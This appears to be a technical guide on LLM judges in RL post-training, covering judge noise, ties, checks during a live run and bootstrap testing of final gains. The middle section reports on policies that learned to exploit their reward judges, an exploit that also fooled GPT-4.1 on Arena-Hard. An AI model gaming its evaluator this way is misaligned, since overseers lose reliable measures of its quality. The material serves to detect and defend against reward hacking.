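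Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first HTML version of each table. Acting as the judge, the same model then looked at the picture and the HTML, listed up to five errors, and gave an integer score from 0 to 100 under an enforced schema. The program put these errors into a new prompt, and the model revised the table. After seven revisions, each table had eight versions. Kim ran this loop at temperature zero on 476 tables from financial reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from a wider range of documents (OmniDocBench).

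To measure the noise, Kim had the judge score all eight versions of 39 tables three more times. All three scores were equal for 214 of the 312 versions (68.6%). The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 2.6 points out of 100, and the largest gap was 25.

The loop relied on the judge to rank versions of the same table, and despite that apparent consistency, the rankings hardly repeated. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings. Three unrelated rankings would average about 0.33, though the many ties make this comparison approximate. The same version or versions came top all three times in only 41% of the tables.

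The judge also gave many versions the same score. Among pairs of versions that differed, 49.1% tied on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Even when one version was better by at least 0.05 on the TEDS scale, 42.2% of the pairs tied on FinTabNet and 23.6% on OmniDocBench.

The table shows how the average TEDS score changed, compared with the first version, under different rules for choosing which version to keep:

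| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| One of the eight at random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Judge's favorite, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Judge's favorite, random if tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Judge's favorite, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Best by TEDS | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The last row shows that the loop produced better versions, but on FinTabNet the judge's choices were still worse than keeping the first version. With ties broken at random, they were about as good as a random pick. Keeping the earliest tied version did better mainly because quality fell with each revision, so any preference for early versions would have helped. On OmniDocBench the judge recovered 20% to 28% of the possible gain.

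Other judges didn't solve the problem. Kim had GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Opus 4.6 score some of the FinTabNet tables, and the versions they scored highest were also worse on average than the first version. Some judges produced far fewer ties, but their rankings had either almost no correlation or a negative correlation with TEDS. Head-to-head comparisons also did no better than picking at random.

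A more cautious rule replaced the current version only if a later one scored higher by a set margin. On FinTabNet, no margin improved on the first version, and at margins of 60 points or more the rule never accepted a revision. On OmniDocBench, a margin of 20 points gave a gain of 0.012. Kim chose that margin after seeing the results for every margin, so the gain is subject to the selection effect and needs a new test.

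Noise in the scores explains the poor choices but not the falling quality. In a control run on 99 tables, Kim replaced the judge's list of errors with a general request to improve the table, and the average loss was the same. Adding an instruction to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it reduced the share of FinTabNet tables that lost more than 0.10 from 3.6% to 0.8%, but didn't improve the average. The damage seems to have come mainly from asking a model to rewrite tables that were already right, and the judge then failed to detect the damage.

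Some of the judge's mistakes were systematic. For example, FinTabNet puts a section label in an ordinary cell, while the judge favored a heading across the full width of the table. A reader might accept either format, so part of the loss reflects the dataset's conventions rather than worse tables. Kim didn't ask people to grade the tables.

The loop never changed the model's weights, so it isn't direct evidence about GRPO. It does show that a judge can look repeatable and still give almost no information about which of several similar outputs is best. In a smaller check, five other models wrote the tables, and the judge's choices helped the one with the most room for improvement. That fits the formula above, in which selection works better when the candidates differ more.

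### Errors the policy can learn to produce

A policy can't learn to exploit random errors in a judge's scores. If a response gets an 8 by chance, the update makes similar responses more likely, but their later scores average out to the judge's typical score for such responses. If some style or content consistently scores higher than it should, however, the policy produces more of it, which researchers call reward hacking.

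*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) is a controlled test of how this happens with two kinds of judge. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 defined the quality of a response. They then used those scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the large judge's reasoning before giving a score.

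The researchers then used each small judge as the reward to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt, and took the expected score from the judge's token probabilities, so ties and sampling noise had little effect. The gold-standard judge graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with the judges that didn't reason eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Giving the judge a list of criteria for each prompt, or penalizing the policy for moving far from its starting point, didn't prevent the decline.

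With the reasoning judges, scores rose from both the training judge and the gold-standard judge, which the researchers used to measure quality. But when they read more than 100 responses from the most successful policy, they found that it was exploiting the judges instead of answering the requests well. The gold-standard judge had the same weakness as the judge it had trained, and changing its instructions didn't remove it.

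GPT-4.1 had the same weakness. As the judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, it preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The policy started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, yet it ranked above several much stronger ones.

The usual test of a judge, which measures its agreement with a gold-standard judge on ordinary responses from existing models, did not reveal the problem. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for the best fine-tuned judge without reasoning and 0.89 for the best one with reasoning. Training, however, pushes a policy toward responses that the judge scores wrongly. Liu and colleagues found that judges needed both the imitation stage and long reasoning to produce policies that the gold-standard judge scored highly, but those high scores turned out not to mean that the policies were good.

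Averaging several calls doesn't help here, because the error is the same on every call. Averaging can also make matters worse. Suppose seven responses deserve a 6 and get it on average, while an eighth deserves a 2 but exploits the judge and gets a 9 on average. With 1 point of noise and one call per response, the eighth gets an advantage of about +1.9. With 16 calls, which cost 16 times as much, the other scores move closer together and the eighth's advantage rises to about +2.6, so training reinforces the exploit more reliably.

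A panel of judges helps only if the exploit fails on some of them. The Arena-Hard result shows that an exploit can carry over to a judge from another company. Checking responses against facts, code or a correct answer protects better where the task allows it. Otherwise, people have to read the responses.

### Checks during a live run

A higher average reward can come from a better policy, a more lenient judge, or an exploit, and the average alone doesn't show which. Most checks that separate these causes take little extra work because the program already has the data.

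**Parse failures by score and length.** A 1% failure rate is harmful if the failures all fall on long or poor responses, but not if they are random. The program should split the rate by response length and by the score the response eventually received on a retry. For responses that never got a score, the average score of the other responses in the group gives a rough idea of how hard the prompt was. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a training step with 2,000 scores has only about four failures, so it makes sense to pool 50 steps before splitting them.

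**Tie rate.** The dashboard should show the share of tied pairs and the share of groups in which every response got the same score. If ties increase as the average score approaches 10, the responses are too close to the top of the scale for the judge to separate them. Harder prompts or a stricter rubric can restore some differences. If ties increase while the average is near the middle of the scale, the responses may have become alike, or the judge may be defaulting to one score.

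**Group spread against noise.** The variance of single scores within a group is the sum of the true variance and the noise variance. To estimate the noise, the program can score a sample of current responses twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores is the noise variance. Suppose this is 0.36:

| Stage | Variance within groups | Minus noise | True spread | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
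| Early | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Late | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The variance within each group should be calculated by dividing by 7, not 8. Late in training, four fifths of the variation in the scores is noise, and the developer can average the scores from more judge calls, find harder prompts or stop training. The same amount of noise was acceptable earlier in the run, so a single test before training isn't enough.

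**A fixed set and a second judge.** At regular intervals, the training judge should rescore a stored set of responses, and a judge from a different model family should score some of the policy's new ones. Together they narrow down why the reward is rising:

| Training judge on the fixed set | Second judge on new responses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Rises | Real improvement, or an exploit that works on both judges |
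| Unchanged | Flat or falling | The policy is exploiting the training judge |
| Rises | Flat | The training judge has become more lenient |

Liu and colleagues saw the pattern in the second row with their non-reasoning judges. With their reasoning judges, they saw the pattern in the first row, and only reading the responses showed which of the two explanations for that pattern was right.

People should read some of the highest-scoring responses, where exploits are most likely, and a random sample, which shows how common they are. If an exploit appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including it. If 100 random responses contain no examples of the exploit, its true rate is probably below 3%. Zhu and Kang used the same calculation to put an upper limit on their GPT-5 judge's error rate after finding no mistakes in 100 samples. The calculation assumes that readers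 recognise the problem when they see it.

The developer should set rules in advance for stopping the run. Ayyagari's limit on parse failures is one such rule. Another might pause the run if the second judge's average score falls at two checks in a row.

### Testing the final gain

After training, the developer wants to know whether the new policy is better than the old one and by how much. This requires test prompts that weren't used to train the policy or choose the checkpoint. Both policies answer every prompt, and the developer takes the difference between their scores on each one, so that a prompt's difficulty doesn't favor either policy.

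The measured difference depends on which prompts happened to be in the test and on the judge's noise. Ayyagari covers both with a hierarchical bootstrap, a method that repeats the test many times on random samples of its own data. For two policies that have each answered 200 prompts, with five judge scores per answer, it could look like this:

```
repeat 20,000 times:
    draw 200 prompts at random, allowing repeats
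    for each drawn prompt:
        new = one of the 5 scores of the new policy's answer
        old = one of the 5 scores of the old policy's answer
    record the average of (new - old)

interval = the middle 95% of the recorded averages
```

Drawing each prompt once for both policies keeps their scores paired. Drawing one score per answer gives the uncertainty of a test that scores each answer once. If the developer reports the average of all five scores, the program should use those averages and resample only the prompts, since the averages already include the judge noise that remains after averaging.

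If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown an improvement. Its width depends on the numbers of prompts and scores. Suppose the true difference between the two answers varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the noise in each score is 0.6:

| Prompts | Scores per answer | Judge calls | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | ±0.24 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | ±0.21 |
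| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±0.11 |

A gain of 0.2 points would be unclear in the first two tests and fairly clear in the third. Scoring the same answers five times helps very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Ayyagari found the same on public benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine adjacent pairs in a ranking of ten models were too close to separate, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts. A few repeated scores are still useful for measuring the noise.

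The interval doesn't account for the choice of judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to do better, for instance because it was the larger of two models from the same company. Twelve of these expectations held in every run with Gemini, but only eight held with every judge that tested them. The final test should therefore include at least one judge that had no role in training, and report a separate interval for each judge. If the judges disagree about which policy is better, a narrow interval from one of them doesn't resolve the disagreement.

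A single training run is also weak evidence about the training method. Another run with a different random seed could score higher or lower, and resampling prompts and scores doesn't measure that variation. To show that eight judge calls per response train better policies than one call does, a developer has to train several policies each way and compare their average scores. The interval is enough to support the narrower claim that this particular policy improved, provided people have also read a sample of its answers.
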